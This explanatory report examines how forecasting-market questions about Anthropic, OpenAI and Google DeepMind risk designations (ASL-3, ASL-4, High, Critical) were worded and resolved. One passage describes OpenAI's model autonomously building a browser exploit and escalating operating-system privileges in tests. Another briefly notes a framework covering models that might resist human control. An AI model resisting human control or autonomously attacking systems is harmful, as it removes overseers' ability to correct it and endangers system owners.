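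Other tests gave contrary results or were no longer informative. On the knowledge questions, Claude Opus 4 did slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of the 33, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Claude Opus 4 beat the expert average of 22.1% on a virology test with images, but so had Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2.

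Anthropic did not use a formula to combine these results. Claude Sonnet 4 also scored in the undecided zone on both virology tasks, yet Anthropic found that it did not need ASL-3. The company gave weight to the overall gap between the two models and to the reports of outside testers, several of whom said that Claude Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. A trader who had seen the full table in advance could have predicted that Anthropic would find the case difficult, but would have had little basis for predicting an unhedged finding either way.

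### The dispute

After the release, the market's author quoted Anthropic's statement that it had activated the ASL-3 standards and proposed to resolve Yes the next morning unless someone objected. A trader replied that Anthropic seemed specifically not to be claiming that Claude Opus 4 was ASL-3, and quoted the company's caveat. The author agreed that this mattered, pointed to the phrase "without hedging" in the market's description, and decided not to resolve the market until Anthropic made a final determination about the model.

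The phrase decided the outcome, since the author had been ready to resolve Yes before considering it. Creators of other Manifold markets on ASL-3 disagreed about how to resolve them after the same announcement. For example, *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*, which relied on its creator's best judgement, resolved Yes on 23 May despite the same objection.

Withholding resolution in May was fair to both sides, because seven months remained in which Anthropic might say more. But Anthropic had no deadline for the determination the author was waiting for. The company had said that it would continue to evaluate Claude Opus 4 but not when it would finish, and it would have less reason to finish once newer models replaced that one. If no determination came by the end of the year, the market's terms called for No.

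Traders seemed to expect a good deal of leniency from the market's author. After the exchange, while the market was still open, the price was 89%. The market could resolve Yes if an unhedged announcement came before the deadline or if the author decided to count something less. A trader who put the chance of an unhedged announcement at 50% could justify that price only by believing that, without one, the author would still resolve Yes 78% of the time (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.78 = 0.89). The market was small, with 36 traders and about M1,800 in trades, so the price may reflect only a few people's views.

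### Yes, No or N/A

A resolver could defend Yes by starting from the change in terminology. From October 2024, ASL-3 was a set of safeguards, so an ASL-3 system could sensibly mean only a system under those safeguards. Anthropic announced such a system without hedging, and its caveat was only about whether the model had passed a capability threshold. The 2023 footnote supports this reading, since Anthropic had always meant ASL primarily as a name for measures. The model also appears to meet the substance of the copied definition. In a trial, people using Claude Opus 4 scored two and a half times as high as a group with ordinary internet access, which looks like a substantial increase over a non-AI baseline.

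The problem with the last point is that the market depended on whether Anthropic would assert that Claude Opus 4 fitted the definition, not on whether it did. The argument from terminology has a similar flaw. The author defined ASL-3 as a property of systems and wrote that Anthropic must announce that a system "has achieved ASL-3". A company can apply safeguards to any model, including one it knows to be harmless, and nobody would say that the model had achieved something as a result. The "without hedging" condition would also have been mostly unnecessary if activating safeguards were enough, because companies seldom hedge about whether they have switched something on.

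The case for No is that Anthropic said in several documents that it had not determined whether the model had passed the capability threshold, and the market's description required an unhedged assertion. Resolving No also applies the deadline as the author wrote it. It is harsh on traders who correctly predicted that Claude would become capable enough to worry Anthropic and were wrong only about how the company would phrase its concern, but the question they were trading on was about phrasing.

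N/A is the hardest resolution to justify. Anthropic could still have made an announcement that everyone would have accepted, by saying that Claude Opus 4 had passed the CBRN-3 threshold and therefore needed ASL-3 safeguards. That was possible even if, as one could argue, the market assumed Anthropic sorted its models into levels and this assumption failed in October 2024. The persuasion question in the AI 2025 survey was different, because OpenAI had stopped making the judgement altogether. The market also had an explicit rule for resolving if there was no announcement, and cancelling the market would have reversed the profits of traders who had already sold.

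### What Anthropic said later

Anthropic did not withdraw its caveat about Claude Opus 4 in a later article on biological risk. It described the activation as "a precautionary decision", made because it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons.

The statement that came closest to meeting the market's terms was in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released under the ASL-3 Standard in November 2025, more than a month before the deadline. The section on CBRN risks contains the sentence "As a result, we determined ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate." The creator of another Manifold market, who had answered "not yet" for Claude Opus 4, thought this was significantly clearer than Anthropic's earlier statements and planned to count it.

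The sentence no longer refers to provisional action, and a creator with Manifold's usual discretion could reasonably have accepted it as the final determination the market required. But it is still a determination about safeguards. The policy then in force defined the ASL-3 Standard as the level needed when Anthropic cannot certify a model as suitable for ASL-2, so the safeguards could be "appropriate" for a model whose status remained open. Anthropic continued to use the term for safeguards after the deadline. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy as rewritten in February 2026 commits the company to maintain "at least ASL-3 protections" for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds.

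It is unclear how the author finally resolved the market. Based on the question's wording, No was the better answer in December 2025, as it had been in May, but Claude Opus 4.5 made Yes much easier to defend.

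## Precautionary designations at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers have made announcements similar to Anthropic's about Claude Opus 4. A developer can say publicly that it has found a dangerous capability in a model, that it is assuming the capability is present as a precaution, or that it cannot yet rule it out. OpenAI has made all three kinds of statement since July 2025, including two about the same capability in one system card. Google DeepMind has an additional category, a warning that a model may soon reach a threshold.

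### Biology at OpenAI

OpenAI began by designating ChatGPT Agent High as a precaution, according to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). It released GPT-5 with the same designation a month later. In March 2026, the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) still described the company as "continuing to treat" its newest model as High. By then the precaution had lasted eight months and become the normal status of a leading OpenAI model.

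The card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how OpenAI decides on a designation. OpenAI gave the model four tests of laboratory knowledge and compared each score with a mark based on how human experts did. Because OpenAI trains its models to refuse many questions about dangerous biology, it also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper bound on what the model knows.

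| Test | OpenAI's mark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four marks on the upper-bound scores and two on the raw ones. OpenAI suspects that two of the three tests it counts as passed are saturated, meaning that recent models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them, and it may retire those tests. It therefore concluded that it should treat the model as High "precautionarily", but added that laboratory studies of how much a model helps people at the bench might change the conclusion.

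In the summary of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "determined" that Astra reaches the High level in biology and chemistry, but a few paragraphs later it presented this as an assumption. A resolver who read only the summary would record it as a finding. The longer passage deserves more weight for questions about what OpenAI had established, because it sets out the evidence and names what is missing. The summary is enough for questions about how OpenAI rated the model.

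OpenAI used the firmer language again in November 2026 for GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company as having determined that both models meet the High threshold in biology, and notes that scores on the High-level tests had fallen slightly since GPT-6 Astra. Those scores provided no new evidence for the firmer wording.

### Cybersecurity at OpenAI

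Version 2 of OpenAI's framework rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it would plan as though each new model might reach that level. The first model it treated as High was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. In March, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model to carry the High cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI again wrote only that it was "treating" the model as High.

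OpenAI later described these decisions inconsistently. In August 2026 it wrote that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "at the High (rather than Critical) threshold". Three and a half weeks later it referred to the February model as the first it had "treated as" High. A resolver who relied only on the August post to settle an old question could easily conclude that OpenAI had found GPT-5.4 to be High, when in March it had reported treating the model as High as a precaution.

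Critical is a much higher bar, and OpenAI must have safeguards for it during development as well as at release. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them
- given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish against hardened targets

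On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical threshold for Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI tightened its security controls, began monitoring every agentic use of the model, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company now believed Astra met the threshold, and called it the first model OpenAI was designating at that level. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with a card stating that it had "determined" that the model met the threshold.

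A question that closed on 31 August would therefore have missed resolving Yes by one day. The safeguards would not have been a reliable guide either, because OpenAI had begun strengthening them before it reached a finding.

The finding was stronger than anything OpenAI had published about biology. In the most demanding tests, OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but did not give it ideas or steer its research. The model had source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 subagents. It found previously unknown flaws in a browser and built a working exploit in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that the browser build used in the test lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed 12 more hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. On an operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control in less than 12 hours.

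One could dispute whether that amounts to "many" hardened systems. In tests the security firm Irregular ran for OpenAI, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own results also rested partly on a benchmark where Astra scored 100%, a score the company thought might be inflated because the model had memorized old vulnerabilities. OpenAI built a replacement from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor.

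None of this would affect a question about what OpenAI reports, because OpenAI stated its conclusion without a caveat. It would matter a great deal for a question about whether Astra *is* Critical that left the judgement to a resolver. In November OpenAI also rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical.

### Alert thresholds at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's framework distinguishes between a warning that a model might reach a critical capability level (CCL) before the next round of testing and a finding that it has reached one. The warning comes when a model passes an alert threshold, set below the CCL, on what the company calls early warning evaluations. The threshold has to be far enough below the CCL to cover the progress between rounds. In the first version of the framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress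 in fine-tuning.

A Google DeepMind alert gives the public less information than a precautionary High designation from OpenAI. OpenAI's "treat as High" means the model may already have the capability, whereas Google DeepMind's alert can mean the current model lacks it but a successor might have it.

In an early case, Google DeepMind reported in the first half of 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for its cyber "uplift" level, which concerns help with high-impact cyberattacks, but had not reached the CCL. It thought that revised versions of the model might reach the CCL in the following months, so it planned more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards. When it released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it reported the same result. A forecaster who took the first alert to mean that a model would soon reach the CCL would have been too early.

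Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a slower mode for hard problems that Google DeepMind released in August 2025, was closer to ChatGPT agent's position. The company reported that the model had enough technical knowledge about CBRN weapons to reach the alert threshold for that CCL, and applied additional safeguards as a precaution while it continued to evaluate the model. It published these results in documents accompanying the models, although Stelling and colleagues had found no commitment to do so in the framework.

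Version 3.0 of the framework, published in September 2025, complicates any question written before it. Google DeepMind merged the cyber levels, added a CCL for harmful manipulation, which concerns models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and extended its treatment of models that might resist human control. A question about the former cyber autonomy level, which covered fully automated attacks on poorly defended organisations, no longer has a level to resolve on, much like the survey's persuasion question. A question about cyber uplift still refers to a level with that name, but the level's definition has changed.

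### Three wordings compared

Question writers commonly choose between three events: the developer reports a model as being at a level, reports that the model reaches the capability threshold, or activates the corresponding safeguards. The table applies each wording, with the level's name adjusted to fit, to statements for which the wordings give different answers.

| Developer's statement | "Reported as High" (or Critical, or at the CCL) | "Reaches the threshold" | "Activates the safeguards" |
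|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, biology, July 2025 | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, CBRN, August 2025 | No | No | Arguable |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, cybersecurity, March 2026 | Arguable | No | Yes |
| Astra, Critical in cybersecurity, 7 August 2026 | No | No | Arguable |
| GPT-6 Astra, biology, September 2026 | Yes | Arguable | Yes |

The wording "activates the safeguards" is the easiest to satisfy and usually the easiest to check, but it is less clear when the developer introduces safeguards gradually. OpenAI's August measures for Astra included testing "appropriate for a deployment of these capabilities", but the company was still implementing some of the controls and had not announced that the full set for Critical was in place. It is also debatable whether Google DeepMind's extra protections for Deep Think, applied at an alert, are the safeguards the framework attaches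 to the CCL.

"Reaches the threshold" is the most demanding wording and has the clearest failure condition. It excludes precautionary designations in almost every case. It is ambiguous for GPT-6 Astra in biology only because OpenAI worded the designation as a finding in one place and as a precaution in another. A question writer could avoid this by asking for a finding that the developer does not describe as precautionary anywhere in the same document.

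The wording "reported as High" causes the most disputes, as the survey's CBRN question showed. Adding "by OpenAI" or "in a system card" does not help, because it still leaves unclear whether a precautionary rating counts as a report.

Google DeepMind's terminology removes some of this ambiguity. Suppose a question asked whether the company would report before 2026 that a Gemini model had "reached a CCL". The alerts for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think would not count, because the company uses a separate term, "alert threshold", for what those models reached. If the question instead asked whether a model would "trigger Google DeepMind's cyber threshold", a trader could reasonably argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro's alert resolved it Yes. To avoid that dispute, the question would need to name either the alert threshold or the CCL.

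### The question on AI self-improvement

Metaculus question 38787 is about when OpenAI will report that an AI has reached High and Critical in AI self-improvement, the category that replaced part of model autonomy in 2025. Its wording avoids much of the trouble described above because it requires both a report and a model that has reached the level. A copy on Manifold, *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, covers only High. Its title mentions only achieving the level, but the text beneath adds "As reported by OpenAI".

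Both rely on the definitions in version 2 of OpenAI's framework. A model is High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research and development. OpenAI defines this as either a superhuman research scientist agent or an improvement of a whole model generation, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024.

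In September 2025 the small Manifold market gave these chances that OpenAI would have reported a High model:

| Before | Chance |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | 16% |
| July 2026 | 20% |
| January 2027 | 31% |
| July 2027 | 43% |
| July 2030 | 72% |

For much of the following year, OpenAI's statements pointed to the later dates. In March 2026 it wrote that GPT-5.4 Thinking, like the models before it, did not have "a plausible chance" of reaching High. This was a stronger claim than saying it had not found the capability, and it gave traders good reason to think High was some way off. In September it also rated GPT-6 Astra below High, but less emphatically. On a test of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, Astra solved 78%. That was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol but still below OpenAI's threshold for High.

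OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, 75 days after that card. The company had determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol does not. Mowshowitz quotes this determination, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reported it. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for "admitting this rather than dodging", so at least one close reader had thought it might avoid the label. The market had assigned an 11% probability (31% minus 20%) to the half-year in which the report came.

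That statement settles the High part of the question, because OpenAI named the category and the level, described its conclusion as a determination, and did not present it as a precaution. The answer would be Yes under each of the three wordings, since the company also strengthened its monitoring and security. On Manifold, the options for before 2027 and later dates should resolve Yes and the two earlier ones No, if "Before H2 2026" means before that half-year begins. That literal reading is better, but the label is less clear than an ordinary date, and a trader could read it as "by the end of" the half-year, which would make that option resolve Yes.

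OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it was deploying *externally* at High, which does not exclude an earlier High model that it used only in-house. If OpenAI later disclosed such a model, the Metaculus resolution would probably not change, because the question asks for the date of the report. Manifold's title asks when a model achieves the level, so a creator might move the date back. This would change an answer only if the in-house model had reached High before July 2026. That seems unlikely given what OpenAI wrote about GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-6 Astra in September, although neither statement covered every model inside the company.

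The Critical part was still open in early December 2026. OpenAI had rated no model Critical for self-improvement, and its Critical ratings in cybersecurity do not count because the question is about self-improvement. Under the route based on faster model generations, OpenAI would need several months of sustained acceleration before it could report that a model had met the definition. The other route has no waiting period, but it also has no numerical threshold, so much would depend on what OpenAI's leadership was willing to call superhuman. If OpenAI handled this threshold as it handled cybersecurity in August, it would first announce that it could not rule Critical out. That announcement would not be enough under the wording of 38787, and forecasters would have to estimate how long OpenAI would take to make a definite finding.

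## Markets that keep the original definitions

Version pinning ties a forecasting question to one dated version of a framework, so that later rewrites don't affect it. Two Manifold users did this. Hedgehog pinned three markets to version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who criticised OpenAI's 2025 rewrite, pinned one market to OpenAI's December 2023 text and two to Anthropic's 2023 definition of ASL-3. Both companies later changed their texts while traders still held shares.

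### Hedgehog's three markets

In Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?*, a system from any developer could count if a credible research institution disclosed it publicly and referred explicitly to the ASL framework. If traders reasonably disagreed about who was credible, Hedgehog would run a one-week poll. The market would stay open for six months after the first qualifying disclosure, in case an older model turned out to have qualified earlier. The answer was the quarter in which the model finished training, regardless of when it was announced. This keeps a developer's publication schedule from affecting the answer, but it relies on the date training finished, which developers don't have to publish.

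The other two markets were about Anthropic alone. Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system that they claim qualifies* also used the training date. Manifold's *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3* was about why the model would qualify, since version 1.0 allowed either misuse risk or autonomy as a reason. Both would resolve on Anthropic's "first clear public disclosure" that it had trained a model and found it to qualify. If Anthropic announced a policy that prevented such a disclosure, one market would resolve N/A after a year and the other after six months. Anthropic kept publishing but stopped using "ASL-3" for models, a change that Hedgehog's annulment rule did not cover.

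On 1 May 2025, three weeks before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Hedgehog updated the market on misuse and autonomy. Anthropic had by then replaced its single autonomy test with thresholds for automated AI research and, below them, a checkpoint for software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Hedgehog decided that the market would resolve Yes if Anthropic claimed to have passed its CBRN threshold before reaching any of the new thresholds or the checkpoint, because the tests had persisted "more or less as is". This served as a successor clause, which specifies what counts if a developer replaces its framework.

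That was true of the length of the tasks but not of the scoring. In version 1.0, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, and a model reached the threshold by passing half the tasks. For Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's two checkpoint tests used 42 real programming problems. The model had to solve more than half of them on average over ten runs, and it solved an average of 16.6.

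A model can fail the newer test and pass the older one with the same answers. Suppose it always solves 12 of the 42 problems and has a 15% chance of solving each of the other 30. It averages 16.5 per run (12 + 30 × 0.15), which fails the newer test. But the chance of failing one of those 30 problems ten times in a row is only about 20% (0.85¹⁰), so over ten runs the model should solve about 36 of the 42 at least once and easily pass under the old scoring.

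Claude Opus 4 may therefore have met the autonomy standard in version 1.0, in which case it is unclear whether misuse was the first route to ASL-3. Still, Hedgehog's translation was sensible. The market was tied to the five tasks in version 1.0, which were placeholders that Anthropic said would "almost certainly change substantially". One was to write a program that spreads itself across a test network, and results on bug fixes are little evidence of whether a model can do that.

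### One announcement, three rulings

Hedgehog treated Anthropic's announcement about Claude Opus 4 differently in each market.

| Hedgehog's market | Ruling on Claude Opus 4 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When any developer would first have an ASL-3 system | Counts provisionally, unless Anthropic later decides the model is ASL-2 | "Other", 24 November 2025 |
| When Anthropic would first train a model it found to be ASL-3 | Counts, with a poll on when training ended | Unclear |
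| Whether misuse or autonomy would be the reason | Not yet | Unclear, though Hedgehog later planned to count Claude Opus 4.5, which implies Yes |

The rulings on the two Anthropic markets are hard to reconcile, because both contain the same sentence about a clear disclosure. When a trader on Manifold asked whether the announcement settled the market on misuse, Hedgehog called the case "a bit dicey" and quoted Anthropic's caveat. In the market on training dates, Hedgehog planned to use Claude Opus 4 and to wait three months in case Anthropic reversed its provisional decision. If Anthropic said nothing more, only the market on training dates would count the model.

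Anthropic said little more, and in August 2025 its *Claude 4.1 System Card* still described the ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and its successor as "a precautionary measure". The market about any developer resolved in November anyway. Its listed quarters ended with the first quarter of 2025, so "Other" meant that the model had finished training later. Hedgehog had added the six-month wait to catch older models, but it ended up giving Anthropic time to object.

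The planned poll shows the weakness of using a training date. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4 on web pages from as late as March 2025 and released it in May, so training ended in the first or second quarter. The second is more likely, because Anthropic was testing successive versions of the model while it trained them. Voters would know little more than this, and some of them might hold shares. Even after Hedgehog posted the plan, traders were still putting 49% on quarters before 2025, which the March data rules out for Claude Opus 4. The market had only 13 traders, so few people had much reason to correct the prices.

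### Mowshowitz and "dangerously ASL-3"

Mowshowitz's two markets on ASL-3 quoted the definition from Anthropic's 2023 summary but left the decision to Mowshowitz's "best judgment". Mowshowitz promised to give large weight to Anthropic's statements and to polls, but reserved the right to overrule them. Under the criteria, a model would have "low-level autonomous capabilities", the second half of the definition, if reasonable people would be tempted to give it autonomous tasks with real stakes because it was worth the money.

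Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2024 be dangerously ASL-3* resolved No. One trader thought OpenAI's o3 might qualify, but OpenAI had not yet released it, and the criteria required release to at least a substantial group of outside testers. The 2025 edition used the same criteria and resolved Yes on 23 May. A trader objected that the market was about a model's capabilities, whereas Anthropic had announced only safety measures. Mowshowitz replied that having to deploy the ASL-3 precautions "makes it ASL-3".

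The title had already caused some confusion. A trader asked whether "dangerously" meant that the model had to be one Anthropic's own rules would bar from release, and Mowshowitz said that any released ASL-3 model would count. Another asked whether the market would wait for Anthropic's verdict on a model released at the end of the year, and Mowshowitz said it would if the answer wasn't obvious. In May there were seven months left and Anthropic had said that more detailed study was needed, so traders who relied on that reply had some reason to complain.

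The autonomy half of the definition offers a better argument for Yes than the one Mowshowitz gave. Anthropic described the Claude 4 models as able to do complex coding "autonomously for sustained periods of time", which is close to the paid, unsupervised work that Mowshowitz had in mind. But Mowshowitz had also promised to use Anthropic's definition if the company clarified the term. The closest Anthropic came to clarifying it was the checkpoint for two-to-eight-hour tasks, and Claude Opus 4 had passed one of the company's two tests for that checkpoint and failed the other. Resolving Yes was within the discretion Mowshowitz had claimed, but a trader could not have derived that answer from the pinned definition alone.

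### Which High threshold comes first

Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* is tied more strictly to the original definitions. Mowshowitz fixed them as they stood on 19 December 2023, the day after OpenAI published its framework, and a model from any developer counts, released or not. OpenAI had given two routes to High in cybersecurity and two in CBRN, so its four categories produced six options. A seventh option wins if no model is known to have reached any of them by 2030. Otherwise Mowshowitz picks a winner once at least 90% confident that it came first. At one stage traders gave open-ended machine-learning work the highest probability, at 23%, followed by persuasion at 19% and help for novices with CBRN threats at 17%.

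Traders soon objected that the thresholds were unclear. One pointed out that existing models, with their safeguards removed, could probably advise on making a simple chemical weapon. Mowshowitz answered that this would presumably not count, and promised to read the phrase as Anthropic had meant it, asking the company if necessary, although the phrase was OpenAI's. Another trader argued that undergraduates already have the knowledge and that the real obstacle is getting materials and equipment. A third replied that the model's help would have to make the difference, but neither could tell from the framework whether a correct list of steps was enough or whether someone had to build the weapon.

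When a trader asked what would happen if a model had already met a threshold before OpenAI published it, Mowshowitz said the threshold would take precedence. That was consistent with the rules, but it meant that how strictly a single phrase was read could settle the market on the day it opened.

Pinning could not fix this vagueness, which was in the original text. OpenAI had called its own levels "speculative" and said it would keep refining them. Mowshowitz's review, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, found the framework "very vague" and in need of fleshing out in several places. OpenAI clarified some points in 2025, for example by stating which tools it would compare a model's help against, but those clarifications don't apply to a market pinned to the 2023 text.

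The 90% rule requires Mowshowitz to be confident about the order of events as well as the events themselves. By September 2026 there was little doubt that a model had met the old cybersecurity threshold. It required working exploits against hardened targets without human help, and GPT-6 Astra had built one for a browser. But OpenAI had been treating its leading models as High in biology since July 2025 without definitive evidence. Suppose Mowshowitz saw a 30% chance that one of those earlier models had met the old threshold for helping novices. The chance that cybersecurity came first would then be at most 70%, and no option would reach 90%. The 2030 option would not help, since it applies only if there is no known success.

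### What pinning costs

Pinning the original definitions kept these markets resolvable. Hedgehog and Mowshowitz could still resolve markets on ASL-3 after Anthropic had stopped using the term for models, whereas the AI 2025 survey's organisers annulled their persuasion question when OpenAI dropped the category. The resolver only has to read the result as long as the developer tests against the pinned text, but once the developer stops, someone else has to produce the finding. By May 2026, Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.8 under its policy covered chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment, but did not include the 2023 autonomy test.

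Hedgehog translated the old test into the new thresholds, which kept the market tied to something Anthropic would publish but lost some of the original meaning. Mowshowitz's approach keeps that meaning, but traders have to predict one person's opinion of it. A poll spreads the judgment among many people without adding any evidence. It suits a question like "is this institution credible?", on which ordinary traders can have a reasonable view, much better than a question about when a company finished training a model. The market that required an announcement "without hedging" avoided these problems by depending only on Anthropic's words, so it could resolve No however capable Claude became.

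### Would a 2026 model meet the 2023 persuasion threshold?

The persuasion option in Mowshowitz's market shows how hard these markets can be to resolve. Under the December 2023 text, a model is rated High if it can create content with "empirically comparable persuasive effectiveness to a country-wide change agent". It is rated Medium if it is as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper, or a one-to-one conversation with an ordinary person. OpenAI's models had reached Medium when the company dropped the category.

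OpenAI did not say who counts as a country-wide change agent. One trader argued that the threshold had already been met, because human propaganda had never swayed an election through persuasion alone. OpenAI's stated rationale points the other way, since it says that such a person "could dramatically affect elections". A resolver would have to start by choosing between two readings:

- **Effect per person.** The model's content changes the minds of those who see it about as much as a leading national campaigner's content does.
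- **Effect on a country.** The model could move public opinion as a whole, which for a human campaigner also depends on fame, organisation and repetition.

The first reading is better because OpenAI defined persuasive capability by the level of human content that a model could make almost free to produce, and the threshold itself is about content. It is also the only one that anyone could test without running a real campaign.

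A suitable trial would randomly assign people to four groups. One would see nothing relevant, one would read an op-ed, one would see a successful national campaigner's material, and one would talk to the model. Researchers would measure opinions on a 100-point scale, preferably again some weeks later. Suppose the op-ed moves people by 2 points and the campaigner by 4. To tell Medium from High, the trial has to measure the model's effect to within about a point. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, this takes about 5,000 people per group, or 20,000 in total. The standard error of the difference between two groups is then 25 × √(2/5,000) = 0.5 points, for a margin of roughly one point either way. Researchers would also need to test several campaigners and issues, because a model might match a weak speaker on an obscure subject but lose to a strong one on abortion or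 immigration.

OpenAI is unlikely to run such a trial for this purpose. Its Frontier Governance Framework defines no tiers for harmful manipulation and describes the company's approach as "exploratory", and OpenAI prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. Monitoring might uncover an influence campaign that used a model, but the campaign's failure would not show that the model was unpersuasive, and its success might be due to money or reach. Anthropic left persuasion out of its 2025 commitments because it did not think the capability was well enough understood. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, and tests against it would be relevant, but the threshold is not defined by comparison with a national campaigner.

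A leading 2026 model could plausibly meet the threshold on the per-person reading, but its progress in coding or mathematics is weak evidence that it does. A resolver who needs 90% confidence should not reach it without a trial like the one above. Persuasion wins the market only if a model met that threshold before any other High threshold, so the trial would have to cover models from before Astra's browser exploit, some of which may no longer be available. Developers still publish results on cybersecurity, biology and AI research, so those options can win on existing evidence. A trader should therefore price persuasion well below the chance that a model met the persuasion threshold first.

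## The ASL-4 questions after Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

ASL-4 had no definition when forecasters first asked about it, so question writers could not tie their questions to one. In 2023 Anthropic described the level as "not yet defined as it is too far from present systems" and said only that it would probably involve a large increase in autonomy and the potential for misuse. In 2025 the company published thresholds that forecasters took to mark the start of ASL-4. In February 2026, while questions meant to run for years were still open, it replaced them with thresholds that have no ASL number.

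### The questions and their forecasts

Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher* had the same deadline as the ASL-3 market and the same rule against hedging. Its definition of ASL-4 was Anthropic's sentence about the level, which was still undefined, so Anthropic would have had to define ASL-4 before the market could resolve Yes. Traders put the chance of a Yes at 6% in January 2025, and *AI and Biological Risk* quoted 7% later that year. Anthropic made no such announcement, so the market's terms called for No. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring its policy "before we reach these higher levels".

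Metaculus posted three questions on the subject after the release of Claude Opus 4. Question 38590 is about when Anthropic will reach ASL-4. Question 38589, Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025), concerns "CBRN risk level 4". Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system has reached* (2025) covers two levels of automated AI research. Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4 [metaculus]* is a copy of 38590 that adds "As reported by Anthropic". Its creator referred traders to Metaculus for the detailed criteria but said they "closely track the intuitive spirit of the question".

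| Question | Date of forecast | Participants | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, ASL-4 announcement before 2026 | January 2025 | 9 | 6% |
| Metaculus, AI research level 4 | July 2025 | 2 | 14 August 2027 |
| Metaculus, AI research level 5 | July 2025 | 2 | 22 February 2028 |
| Metaculus 38589, CBRN level 4 | November 2025 | 3 | 16 October 2027 |
| Manifold copy of 38590 | December 2025 | 5 | 12% before July 2026, 50% before January 2028, 63% before July 2030 |

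These numbers are the opinions of a handful of people, and nobody was checking them closely. On the Manifold copy, the chance was 50% before January 2028 but 48% before July 2028. These can't both be right, because anything that happens before January has also happened before July. A trader could have bought No on the first and Yes on the second for about M0.98 and been guaranteed at least M1 back.

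The forecasts also fit together poorly. If the Metaculus dates are medians, as they normally are, forecasters there gave CBRN level 4 and AI research level 5 each at least a 50% chance of arriving by late February 2028. Assuming that either one would have brought a model to ASL-4, and that the two were independent, the chance of reaching ASL-4 by then would be 75% or more (1 − 0.5 × 0.5). The Manifold traders put ASL-4 at about 50%. They may have expected the two capabilities to arrive together, or doubted that Anthropic would use the name ASL-4. There is no way to tell, because the Manifold market had five traders and the Metaculus questions had no comments.

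### How ASL-4 almost got a definition

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 evaluations before training any ASL-3 model, as part of a plan to write the rules for each level before it needed them. It deliberately left the safeguards for ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it found them hard to specify for models several generations away.

The thresholds that forecasters later linked to ASL-4 came from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025):

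- **CBRN-4:** a model can substantially improve the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes that have expert teams, for example by designing novel weapons.
- **AI R&D-4:** a model can do everything expected of a junior researcher who works for Anthropic remotely.
- **AI R&D-5:** a model can dramatically accelerate effective scaling, which combines growth in computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency.

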